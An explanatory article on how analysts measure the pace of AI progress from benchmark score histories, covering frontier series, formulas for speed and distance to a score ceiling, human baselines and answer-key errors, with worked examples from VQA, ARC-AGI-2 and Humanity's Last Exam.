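# Measuring the pace of AI progress from benchmark score histories: speed and distance to the ceiling

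## What does a leaderboard record over time?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. A model's score is most often the share of tasks it gets right, though many benchmarks count errors instead, so a lower score is better. A leaderboard is a table of these scores, with each model's name and usually the date of its result. The table can be sorted by score to rank the models, or by date to show a history of what AI systems could do. People who study the pace of AI progress work from that history.

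Most entries in such a history matter little to them. They want the best score that anyone had reached by each date. That list of best scores is the frontier series, or running maximum; research papers often call it the state-of-the-art curve. To build one, an analyst goes through the scores in order of date and keeps a score only if it beats every earlier one. Take VQA, an early test in which a system answers questions about photographs. The leaderboard page *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on VQA v1 test-dev* includes these five results:

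| Date | System | Score (%) | Best score so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | HieCoAtt | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| 6 June 2016 | MCB | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 12 June 2016 | RAU | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| 2 November 2016 | DAN | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| 11 April 2017 | SAAA | 64.5 | 64.5 |

RAU drops out because MCB had scored higher six days before. The other four are records, including HieCoAtt, since the best earlier system on the page had scored 60.3%. The remaining series can never go down, and it moves in steps. Here it rose 2.4 points in under a week and then 0.3 points over the next ten months. The dates are those of the papers, and the teams had presumably been working in parallel for months, so these steps don't show a week of rapid invention followed by a lull.

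A raw score means little unless the reader knows the benchmark's floor and ceiling. The floor is the score that guessing or a trivial method would get. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, guessing earns 25%. Models can still score below the floor. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that runs many benchmarks itself, measured scores between 13% and 15% for three weaker models, which lost points by writing their answers in the wrong format.

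The ceiling is the score that an analyst treats as the end of the scale: 100%, a human score, or the highest score that errors in the test allow. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that wrong labels in a test set may keep even the best hypothetical model from reaching 100%. Analysts disagree about which ceiling to use. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. The group can be a single person, as it was for the "human performance" on ImageNet, a long-running test of image labelling, in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019).

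A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart. Saturation looks like a flat line on a chart, but Ott and colleagues note that a line can also go flat because the technology has stopped improving at the task or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. If the line is flat far below any plausible ceiling, saturation is unlikely, and counting how many teams were still submitting results would help to decide between the other two explanations.

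Analysts take two measurements from a frontier series. Velocity is the change in the best score per unit of time, and distance to the ceiling is the ceiling minus the current best score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a test in which models carry out tasks on a computer. Velocity was high and the remaining distance was short, with the best model within 6 points of human performance. On the VQA leaderboard in the spring of 2017, the record was barely moving even though it stood 35 points short of 100%. Analysts want both numbers because slow progress doesn't prove that a benchmark is near its ceiling.

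### Where the histories come from

For several years, Papers With Code was the obvious place to look for a score history. The website, launched in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to their code and results. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), it let authors and third parties submit scores and also extracted tables from papers automatically. It joined Facebook's AI group in 2019, with assurances that it would stay "neutral, open and free".

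Papers With Code covered many benchmarks but had few results for many of them. Ott and colleagues, working from a copy of the data made in July 2022, found 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates, which seems the minimum for drawing a trend. The team then estimated how many records the site had missed. They picked 20 datasets, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a random 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen contained a score that was a record at the time. Scaled up, that implies about 291 record-setting papers, of which Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only fourteen papers, sampling error could put the true share anywhere from about a fifth to a half, so the site probably missed at least half of the record-setting papers.

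Such gaps distort the measured speed of progress as well as its level. If the VQA leaderboard had missed the MCB paper, RAU's 63.3% would have counted as the record for June 2016, and the measured gain between mid-June and November would have been 1.0 point instead of 0.1.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed Papers with Code in July 2025. *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), from CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, reports that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The scores themselves seem to have survived. Papers with Code left its full dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub, Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes the evaluation tables, and a Coursera guide to the alternatives also describes the data as still public. López-Moreno and colleagues are more pessimistic, counting the historical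 benchmark tables among the losses and considering the damage not fully recoverable. However, nobody adds to the surviving files, so a frontier series built from them stops in 2025.

Hugging Face has said that it will continue the initiative, but on narrower terms. López-Moreno and colleagues note that a model's results can appear only if the model is publicly available on the company's platform. This excludes every model whose developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) private. According to Stanford HAI, such a model was still in the lead as of March 2026.

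Other would-be successors compile their tables automatically. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) does this for one subfield, the study of network data, by reading the source files of papers. It misses about a fifth of the papers at three major conferences because their source files are not on the preprint server it uses. Its builders also warn that the program may merge results from different test procedures into one leaderboard, and that even people find it hard to judge whether two results are comparable. Papers in their collection regularly quoted a score for a method that was below its best known score, so a single paper's comparison table is a poor guide to the best scores so far.

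Epoch AI avoids much of this by running tests itself. It uses the same settings for every model and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Its *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) combines these results with scores from outside leaderboards and offers a sample script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time, which produces a frontier series. Epoch's own runs leave out models it can't access because companies use them only internally, as Google once did with PaLM and Gopher. A gain therefore enters the record when the developer gives outsiders access to the model, however long the developer has had it.

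The history is also short. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks from 2023 onwards, with 264 models, that Epoch combines into a single scale. The Papers With Code results that Ott and colleagues analysed run from 2008 to the middle of 2021. Anyone who wants a continuous record from the early days of deep learning to the present has to combine sources with different rules.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, does some of that stitching. Its best-known chart follows eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. Each point is the year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, a conversion that is easy to overlook. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. The same chapter lists a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading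 model of September 2025, so "close to 100%" evidently means close to the human baseline, with a good part of the test still unsolved. With only one point a year, the chart also can't date a change of pace to within a few months.

Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking company, runs its own tests on new releases and, like Epoch AI, depends on access to the models. On Arena, people vote on models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, the best models from the top four developers were rated within 25 points of one another. These ratings have no maximum, so they can show which model leads and by how much, but they can't be used to measure distance to a ceiling. Epoch AI leaves such leaderboards out of its joined scale, which needs scores between 0 and 1.

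Developers also publish scores for their own models, in launch announcements and in technical reports known as model cards. These are often the first scores for a new model. Epoch AI says it set up its hub partly because the field relied on such claims. Scores can depend heavily on who runs the test. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, and adds that those who publish scores often leave out the details needed to check this, such as the wording of the prompt.

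The running maximum makes this worse because it keeps only the highest score, which favours the most favourable test conditions and the luckiest run. A series that switches halfway from independent scores to developers' scores could show a ten-point gain with no change in the models.

### How the practice began

People kept score histories of single fields well before anyone tried to cover all of AI. The Swedish Computer Chess Association kept a record of chess programs, Gabriel Synnaeve collected results in speech recognition, and Rodrigo Benenson did the same for computer vision. Katja Grace compared the progress of algorithms in six domains.

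In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, merged these and other collections into one public document. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley asked, "what's the ratio of hype to real progress?" The document, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), divided the field into problems, such as reading comprehension or game playing, and gave many of them one or more metrics. It listed the dated scores of particular systems under the relevant metric. It also included some problems that had no metric, several of them related to safety.

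Its instructions to contributors already address the difficulties of a frontier series. Contributors were to prioritize results at or near the best of their time. If several versions of a paper reported the same score, they were to use the date of the first. If a later version improved the score, they were to enter the first score and its date, or each version separately if it was interesting enough. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this for roughly their first hundred entries. Such details can matter, since a difference of six days determined whether RAU set a record on the VQA leaderboard.

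The EFF project received no updates after 2017. By then a group at Stanford had started the AI Index, which drew some of its data from the EFF (Stanford News, 2017). *The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2017) separated the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture investment, from technical performance on tasks such as understanding images or proving theorems. It also listed a few areas where AI had come close to human performance or passed it, and discussed how awkward such comparisons are. The Index's 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the previous one.

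Forecasters took an interest from the start. Miles Brundage, a researcher who welcomed both projects, had put specific predictions about AI on record in early 2017 so that he and others could check them later. He kept to short horizons, partly because he would soon find out how accurate he had been. A frontier series suits this kind of forecasting because it makes predictions easy to check, such as a prediction that the best score on a given test will pass 80% by December.

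Forecasters now also use these measures to set inputs for models that estimate when AI will reach a much higher level of ability. In a report on its work in 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who used Epoch's joined scale to set the recent rate of software progress in such a model. It also quotes Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, who says that its strategy on AI grants depends heavily on these timelines and that its own analysis often uses numbers from Epoch's reports. Both quotations are testimonials in a document that asks for donations, but they describe specific uses. An error in the measured speed passes into the forecast dates and from there into funding decisions.

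## How are speed and distance to the ceiling calculated?

Suppose that in one year the best score on test A rises from 50% to 70%, while the best score on test B rises from 90% to 96%. Progress was faster on A if speed is measured in points gained (20 versus 6), but faster on B if it is measured as the share of the remaining distance to a 100% ceiling that was closed (60% versus 40%). Both formulas are valid, and there are several others.

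In these formulas, s₁ is the best score at the start of a period, s₂ is the best score at the end, and T is the period's length in years. To begin with, both invented tests have a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

### Points per year

The simplest measure of velocity is the gain divided by the time it took:

points per year = (s₂ − s₁) / T

Test A gained 20 points per year and test B gained 6. Points per year is a useful measure for questions about volume, such as how many more tasks the best model can now do. If each test represented 1,000 jobs that an office needs done, the year's progress would cover 200 more jobs on A and 60 more on B. The formula needs neither a floor nor a ceiling, so analysts don't have to argue about where to set them. But it treats all points as equal, and people dispute whether a point gained at 40% is worth the same as one gained at 90%.

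With a real frontier series, the analyst also has to choose the two dates to measure between. On the VQA leaderboard, the speed was 146 points per year during the six-day jump of June 2016 and about 0.35 over the following ten months. Fitting a straight line through all the records avoids this dependence on two dates, but an ordinary fit gives each record the same weight, so a few months with many new models can outweigh a year with few.

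Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by preparing the same data in four ways. The first version has a point for each record-setting model, and the second has a point for each main numbered release from three large developers. The third uses the best score available on each day. The fourth also has daily values, but it draws a straight line from each record to the next so that more frequent releases don't by themselves look like faster progress. Epoch's broad conclusions were the same in all four versions, which is reassuring, and the check is easy to repeat.

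### Rescaled scores

Points are hard to compare between tests with different floors. A score of 50% is a fair achievement on a test of open questions and no achievement at all on a test of yes-or-no questions. Rescaling puts the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

rescaled score = (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose test A is a multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing earns 25%. Its rise from 50% to 70% becomes a rise from 33% to 60%, or 27 rescaled points. At a score of 70%, the distance to the ceiling is 30 raw points, which is 40% of the usable scale.

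The floor can determine which test shows the larger rescaled gain. If test A has a floor of 0%, its gain is worth 20 rescaled points. If test B consists of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", guessing earns 50%, and B's rise from 90% to 96% is worth 12 rescaled points, less than A's gain. But if "yes" is the right answer to 80% of B's questions, a program that always answers "yes" scores 80%. B's usable scale is then only 20 points long, and the same rise is worth 30 rescaled points, more than A's gain. Ott and colleagues point out that the floor of an unbalanced dataset depends on the dataset, and that the best way to find it would be to run a trivially simple method on each one. Nobody had done so for most of their benchmarks, so they divided each gain by the range of scores seen so far.

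Epoch AI applies the rescaling formula to WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code, but adds a rule that negative results count as zero. Without this rule, the three models that scored below the floor on GPQA Diamond would have rescaled scores of about −16% to −13%. Setting such scores to zero is sensible when bad formatting caused them, as it did for these three, but it also hides any improvement below the floor.

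### Gap closed

Gap closed is the gain as a share of the distance that remained at the start:

gap closed = (s₂ − s₁) / (ceiling − s₁)

The best score on Test A started 50 points below the ceiling and rose by 20, closing 40% of the gap. On Test B it started 10 points below and rose by 6, closing 60%. The share of the gap closed measures the improvement in reliability. On A, the best model used to fail once in every 2 tasks and now fails once in every 3.3. On B, it used to fail once in every 10 tasks and now fails once in every 25. Someone who wants a model to work unattended will care more about the improvement on B, even though it is smaller in points.

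Gap closed doesn't depend on the floor. With rescaled scores, the gain becomes (s₂ − s₁) / (ceiling − floor), and the starting distance becomes (ceiling − s₁) / (ceiling − floor). Dividing the gain by the distance cancels the shared denominator and leaves the original formula. With a floor of 25%, test A gains 26.7 rescaled points out of a remaining 66.7, which is 40% again. An analyst can therefore compare a multiple-choice test with an open-ended one without knowing what score guessing would produce on either.

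Gap closed requires a known ceiling, and a small error in the ceiling has a large effect when scores are close to it. Suppose the official key has a wrong answer for 3% of test B's questions, so a model with perfect knowledge would score 97%. The starting distance to the ceiling then shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the gap closed rises from 60% to 86%. The same correction would raise test A's gap closed only from 40% to 43%.

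### Half-life of the remaining error

Gap closed has another awkward property, which is that nobody can turn it into a yearly rate by dividing by the number of years. If the best models close 40% of the gap on test A every year, they will have closed 64% after two years, since the second year's 40% applies only to what the first year left. The half-life takes care of this. It is the time in which the distance to the ceiling would shrink by half:

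half-life = T × ln 2 / ln[(ceiling − s₁) / (ceiling − s₂)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. On test A the error fell from 50% to 30%, which gives a half-life of 1.36 years. On test B it fell from 10% to 4%, which gives 0.76 years. A shorter half-life means faster progress, so progress was again faster on B. Over periods of equal length, the half-life and the gap closed rank tests in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio of the final error to the initial error. The half-life is the better choice when the periods differ in length.

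The half-life calculation assumes exponential decay, meaning that the error shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period of time. Testing this assumption takes at least three scores, because a half-life can be calculated from any two scores if the second is higher. If test A's best score a year later were 82%, the error would have fallen by 40% again, as the assumption requires.

### Change in log-odds

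Odds are the number of successes for each failure. A score of 50% means odds of 1, a score of 90% means odds of 9, and a score of 96% means odds of 24. The log-odds are the logarithm of this number, and the speed is their change per year:

change in log-odds per year = [ln(s₂ / (100 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (100 − s₁))] / T

Test A comes to 0.85 and test B to 0.98, so B is narrowly ahead. Log-odds give a one-point gain more weight near either end of the scale than in the middle. A rise from 1% to 2% counts for 0.70, as does one from 98% to 99%, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts for only 0.04.

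The scale is stretched in this way because of an assumption about how ability turns into scores. When Epoch AI estimates a model's ability from its answers, it assumes that the log-odds of a right answer to a question equal the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, multiplied by a number that describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If the ability of the best models rises by the same amount every year, so do their log-odds on that question. Their chance of a right answer then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. For a whole benchmark this is only approximately true, because the score averages over questions of different difficulty.

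Change in log-odds is suited to testing whether the best models improved steadily as their scores rose from the bottom of the scale to the top. Their progress in points per year would appear to speed up and then slow down, even if their ability had risen at a constant rate.

Unlike gap closed, log-odds depend on the floor as well as the ceiling. The general form is ln[(s − floor) / (ceiling − s)]. If both invented tests have a floor of 25%, A's change becomes 1.10 and B's becomes 1.00, so A moves ahead. The order switches at a floor of exactly 18%, so a multiple-choice format with five options, which has a floor of 20%, would also put A ahead. Scores at the floor or the ceiling have no log-odds, because calculating them would require taking the logarithm of zero or dividing by zero.

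### Naive time to ceiling

The last measure combines distance with speed:

time to ceiling = (ceiling − s₂) / points per year

Test A has 30 points left and its scores are rising by 20 points per year, so they would reach the ceiling in 1.5 years. Test B has 4 points left at 6 points per year, which would take eight months. The calculation is naive because it assumes that scores will keep rising in a straight line until they reach the ceiling. It is useful as a rough warning that a test will soon reach its ceiling and that someone should start on a replacement.

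| Measure | Test A | Test B | Test B with a ceiling of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per year | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap closed | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| Half-life of the error | 1.36 years | 0.76 years | 0.36 years |
| Change in log-odds per year | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.01 |
| Naive time to ceiling | 1.5 years | 8 months | 2 months |

Under exponential decay or an S-shaped rise, the score approaches the ceiling but never reaches it, so an analyst has to pick a target just below it. From the same two scores on test A, an analyst would forecast that the best models will reach 99% in 1.5 years if the score rises in a straight line, 4.4 years if it follows an S-shaped curve, and 6.7 years under exponential decay.

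The choice of period can affect the estimated time to the ceiling even more than the choice of curve. At the pace of its fast week in 2016, the VQA series would have reached 100% in about three months, but at the pace of the following ten months it would have taken a century.

### Two real series

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give the top score as of 14 May 2025 as 3.0%. Two models reached it, including OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, as cited in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s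 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered the model's release on 17 November, so the period between the two scores is 1.51 years.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2025, reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, has Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2% with tools. The period is about 1.8 years. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% for both tests, the formulas give these results:

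| Measure | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best score | 3.0% to 95.8% | 8% to 74.2% |
| Points per year | 61 | 37 |
| Gap closed | 96% | 72% |
| Half-life of the error | 0.33 years | 0.98 years |
| Change in log-odds per year | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Distance to ceiling | 4.2 points | 25.8 points |
| Naive time to ceiling | 25 days | 8 months |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam by every measure, so the choice of formula here affects only how much faster. They rose 1.7 times as fast in points and about 2.9 times as fast by half-life. Taken literally, the naive time to ceiling implies that a model would solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle by 12 December 2026.

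In both series, test conditions differed between the first and last scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models of January 2025 worked without tools, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 used them. The web page *Humanity’s Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. If tools also added about 8 points to Claude Fable 5.2's score, it would score about 66% without them. This correction would be sizeable but would leave most of the measured progress, with velocity falling from 37 points per year to 32 and the half-life lengthening from 0.98 years to 1.24.

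On ARC-AGI-2, the main worry is how much computing each model could use. The o3 score comes from that model's medium setting. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the predecessor test, ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. Spending a hundred times as much on the same model halved its distance to 100%.

The annual ARC Prize contest offers a more even comparison, because entrants work under tight computing limits and the organisers score them on a hidden set of puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that each system in the 2026 contest had twelve hours on four L4 graphics chips and no internet access. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the winning score of 2025 at 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached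 91.25%. The winning score therefore rose 67 points in a year, with a half-life of 0.32 years, very close to the 61 points and 0.33 years for the commercial models. The fast rise on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does not come simply from companies spending more on each puzzle.

The change in log-odds differs more, at 3.5 per year for the contest and 4.4 for the commercial models. Much of this difference comes from the commercial models' starting score of 3%. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful, because a model can solve a puzzle or two by luck. If the true starting score were 1%, the change in log-odds would be 5.1 per year, and if it were 5%, the change would be 4.0, but gap closed would be 96% either way. Log-odds are therefore a poor choice when a series starts near the floor, where scores are noisy.

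A score from the middle of the period shows how far the measures can diverge on a single series. In early December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. This splits the series in two:

| Period | Points per year | Half-life of the error | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | 62 | 0.88 years | 5.3 |
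| December 2025 to November 2026 | 61 | 0.24 years | 3.8 |

Progress held steady in points, sped up more than threefold by half-life, and slowed down in log-odds.

Measuring progress by the error's half-life shows a speed-up that comes largely from the formula. On an S-shaped curve where the log-odds rise at a constant rate, the percentage rate at which the error shrinks is proportional to the score, so it is about 32 times as high at 96% as at 3%. The half-life therefore keeps getting shorter as scores rise along such a curve, even if the models improve steadily. It is best used only for tests on which the best models already get most of the answers right.

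The slowdown in log-odds is also weak evidence, because it depends on scores at the two extremes of the scale. The slowdown would disappear if the starting score were 5% and the final score were two points higher than it was, since log-odds would then rise by 4.3 per year in the first period and 4.5 in the second. Points per year is the least sensitive of the three measures to such small errors, but its steadiness here proves little about ability unless each point represents the same gain in ability across the whole scale.

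All these figures take 100% as the ceiling. Chollet and colleagues also tested people on the puzzles, and 75% of the attempts succeeded. If that human rate is the ceiling instead, GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost 21 points above it. Gap closed is then 129%, and the half-life and log-odds are undefined because both formulas involve the logarithm of a negative number.

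## What should count as the ceiling?

An analyst could set the ceiling at a perfect score or at the success rate of ordinary people. Other options are the score of an expert, of the best person or of a team, the highest score possible given errors in the answer key, and the best score any model has reached so far.

The table applies six ceilings to test B, the invented test on which the best score rose from 90% to 96% in a year. The human scores are also invented, and 3% of the answers in its answer key are wrong.

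| Ceiling | Level | Distance at the end of the year | Gap closed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 100% | 4 points | 60% |
| Highest score the answer key allows | 97% | 1 point | 86% |
| Best score so far | 96% | 0 points | 100% |
| Best team | 95% | −1 point | 120% |
| Expert | 93% | −3 points | 200% |
| Average person | 80% | −16 points | −60% |

The models improved, but the last figure looks like a decline. They already scored above the average person when the year began, so the formula divides a gain of 6 points by a starting distance of minus 10.

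Setting the distance to zero once models pass people would hide all later progress. On ARC-AGI-2, the 2026 contest winner's 91.25% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% would count as the same result. Dividing the model's score by the human score, as the AI Index does in its best-known chart, keeps later progress visible, but the maximum then varies by test: the lower the human score, the further a line can climb above 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra stands at 128% of human performance on ARC-AGI-2, where a perfect score would be 133%. On a test where people score 95%, a perfect score would be only 105%.

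A human score works better as a milestone than as the ceiling. Someone deciding whether to use a model in place of a typical clerk or a specialist needs to know whether the model has passed that milestone. For measuring speed or judging how long a benchmark will stay useful, the better ceiling is the highest score a model could achieve, because scores have to level off there.

What a perfect score means depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, which leaves them 2 to 4 points below the ceiling. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family, the five averaged 85.8%, about 14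 points below the ceiling. When one success per family was enough, all five scored 100%. The consistency score is the most relevant for anyone who needs a dependable model.

### How researchers measure people

Many benchmark creators publish no human baseline, or publish one but say little about how they obtained it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

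Kang and colleagues then tested how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, reduced each to two answers, and recruited 120 people. The image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant wanted, and the question appeared either before the image or only after it. The online group got 66.9% right when they saw the image briefly and the question afterwards, and 81.0% right when they saw the question first and had no time limit. Of 20 models given the same questions, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and only 6 scored higher than people in the second.

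The discrepancy was largest on V\*, a test of spotting details in high-resolution images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached 60.6% under the best conditions, even with only two answers to choose from. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points below the published human score but about 19 points above the new one. The comparison is approximate because the new study used a sample of 96 questions. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They don't fault the original score, which was meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. They recommend showing the question first and letting people take their time, but they warn against treating even that result as the limit of human ability, since their participants couldn't zoom in.

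Researchers had run into similar trouble with language tests. In 2019, systems built on BERT, then a leading language model, trailed people by nearly 20 points on the tasks introduced in *SuperGLUE* (2019). Four years later, the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined how the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading test, were obtained, and concluded that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman performance.

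One weakness was the small number of questions people answered. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, about 3% of the test set, and scored 89.0%. The best system in the comparison scored 92.4% on the full set. With so few questions, the luck of which ones were chosen can easily move the human score by 6 points in either direction, so a lead of 3.4 points is weak evidence that the system was better.

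Some workers were also paid little or given little time. Online workers on ReCoRD, another SuperGLUE task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and those on SQuAD's first version were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have contributed to how far systems outscored people on ReCoRD. Nobody knows how well the same people would have done with better pay and more time, but the models' developers had a strong incentive to get the best possible score from their systems.

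The human ceiling also depends on how people's answers are combined. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the ceiling is 80%, the average score of annotators who were not dictionary experts. The best system scored 77.7%. Most other SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, usually among five people. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because people tend to get the same questions wrong. Still, WiC's ceiling is the score of a typical person, while most of the other tasks use the score of a small group.

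Expert baselines take much longer to collect. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. At three hours each, the 338 problems would take one person about 1,000 hours, and hardly any mathematician could handle all the branches. A realistic expert baseline would therefore be the combined score of a team of specialists, and a model could beat every individual mathematician and still fall short of it. Comparisons with the best individual are easier in games, where champions are known. Declerck and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played Garry Kasparov.

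Researchers have begun to set standards for reporting human baselines. Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that baselines need more rigour and transparency, and they provide a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, such as which resources people could use, and any differences between the human and model tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These details would let an analyst see whether a milestone is based on the performance of rushed online workers or well-equipped specialists.

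### Errors in the answer key

Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest attainable score, and the leaderboard doesn't show by how much. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

If 3% of an answer key is wrong, those errors account for a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 70% and three quarters of the failures of one that scores 96%.

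People also lose points when the answer key is wrong, which lowers the human baseline. Declerck and colleagues found a BoolQ question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is "yes". A careful reader would answer "no" and be marked wrong. A system trained on similar data can learn patterns that lead it to the official answer, so such errors may help models pass the human score.

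Recent audits of harder tests have found far more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts checked each question and its official answer with help from AI models, and accepted 668 without changes. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently worked out corrections and other experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

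One of the faulty questions is about a method of speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts a proposal if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the hardware. The revised key gives the theoretical answer, which is that the target accepts every time.

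The number of revised questions overstates the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which isn't graded. The models' results give a better estimate of how many revisions matter for scoring. On text-only questions whose wording or official answer had changed, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 30 points, from 19% to 49%. On the full set of text-only questions, it rose by 7.8 points. If the score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. Most of the other models' results imply nearly the same share.

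This allows a rough estimate of the ceiling under the old key. A perfect model would have scored about 74% if it had got none of those questions right. The actual ceiling was higher, because real models did get some of them right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on them before the corrections and 50% afterwards, which suggests that as many as 40% could be answered correctly under the old key. In that case, a perfect model would have scored about 84%.

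Against that ceiling, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% leaves 10 points to go instead of 26. The share of the gap closed since January 2025 rises from 72% to 87%, and the half-life of the remaining error falls from 0.98 years to about 0.6. The ceiling estimate assumes that the corrections are right, that questions with images are about as faulty as the others, and that the uncertain questions all have correct answers. If some of those answers are wrong, the ceiling is even lower. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not settle the answers to about two-thirds or more of the questions that had failed the first check, so the ceiling in these fields is unknown.

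Scores from before and after a correction also aren't directly comparable. Most models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 8 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, about as much as the best score on the original exam rose in three months. An analyst who switched to the corrected version partway through a series would mistake that gain for progress.

FrontierMath has had a similar overhaul, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably justified. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a perfect model might have scored only slightly above 67%, and a plateau there would have looked like a limit of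 AI.

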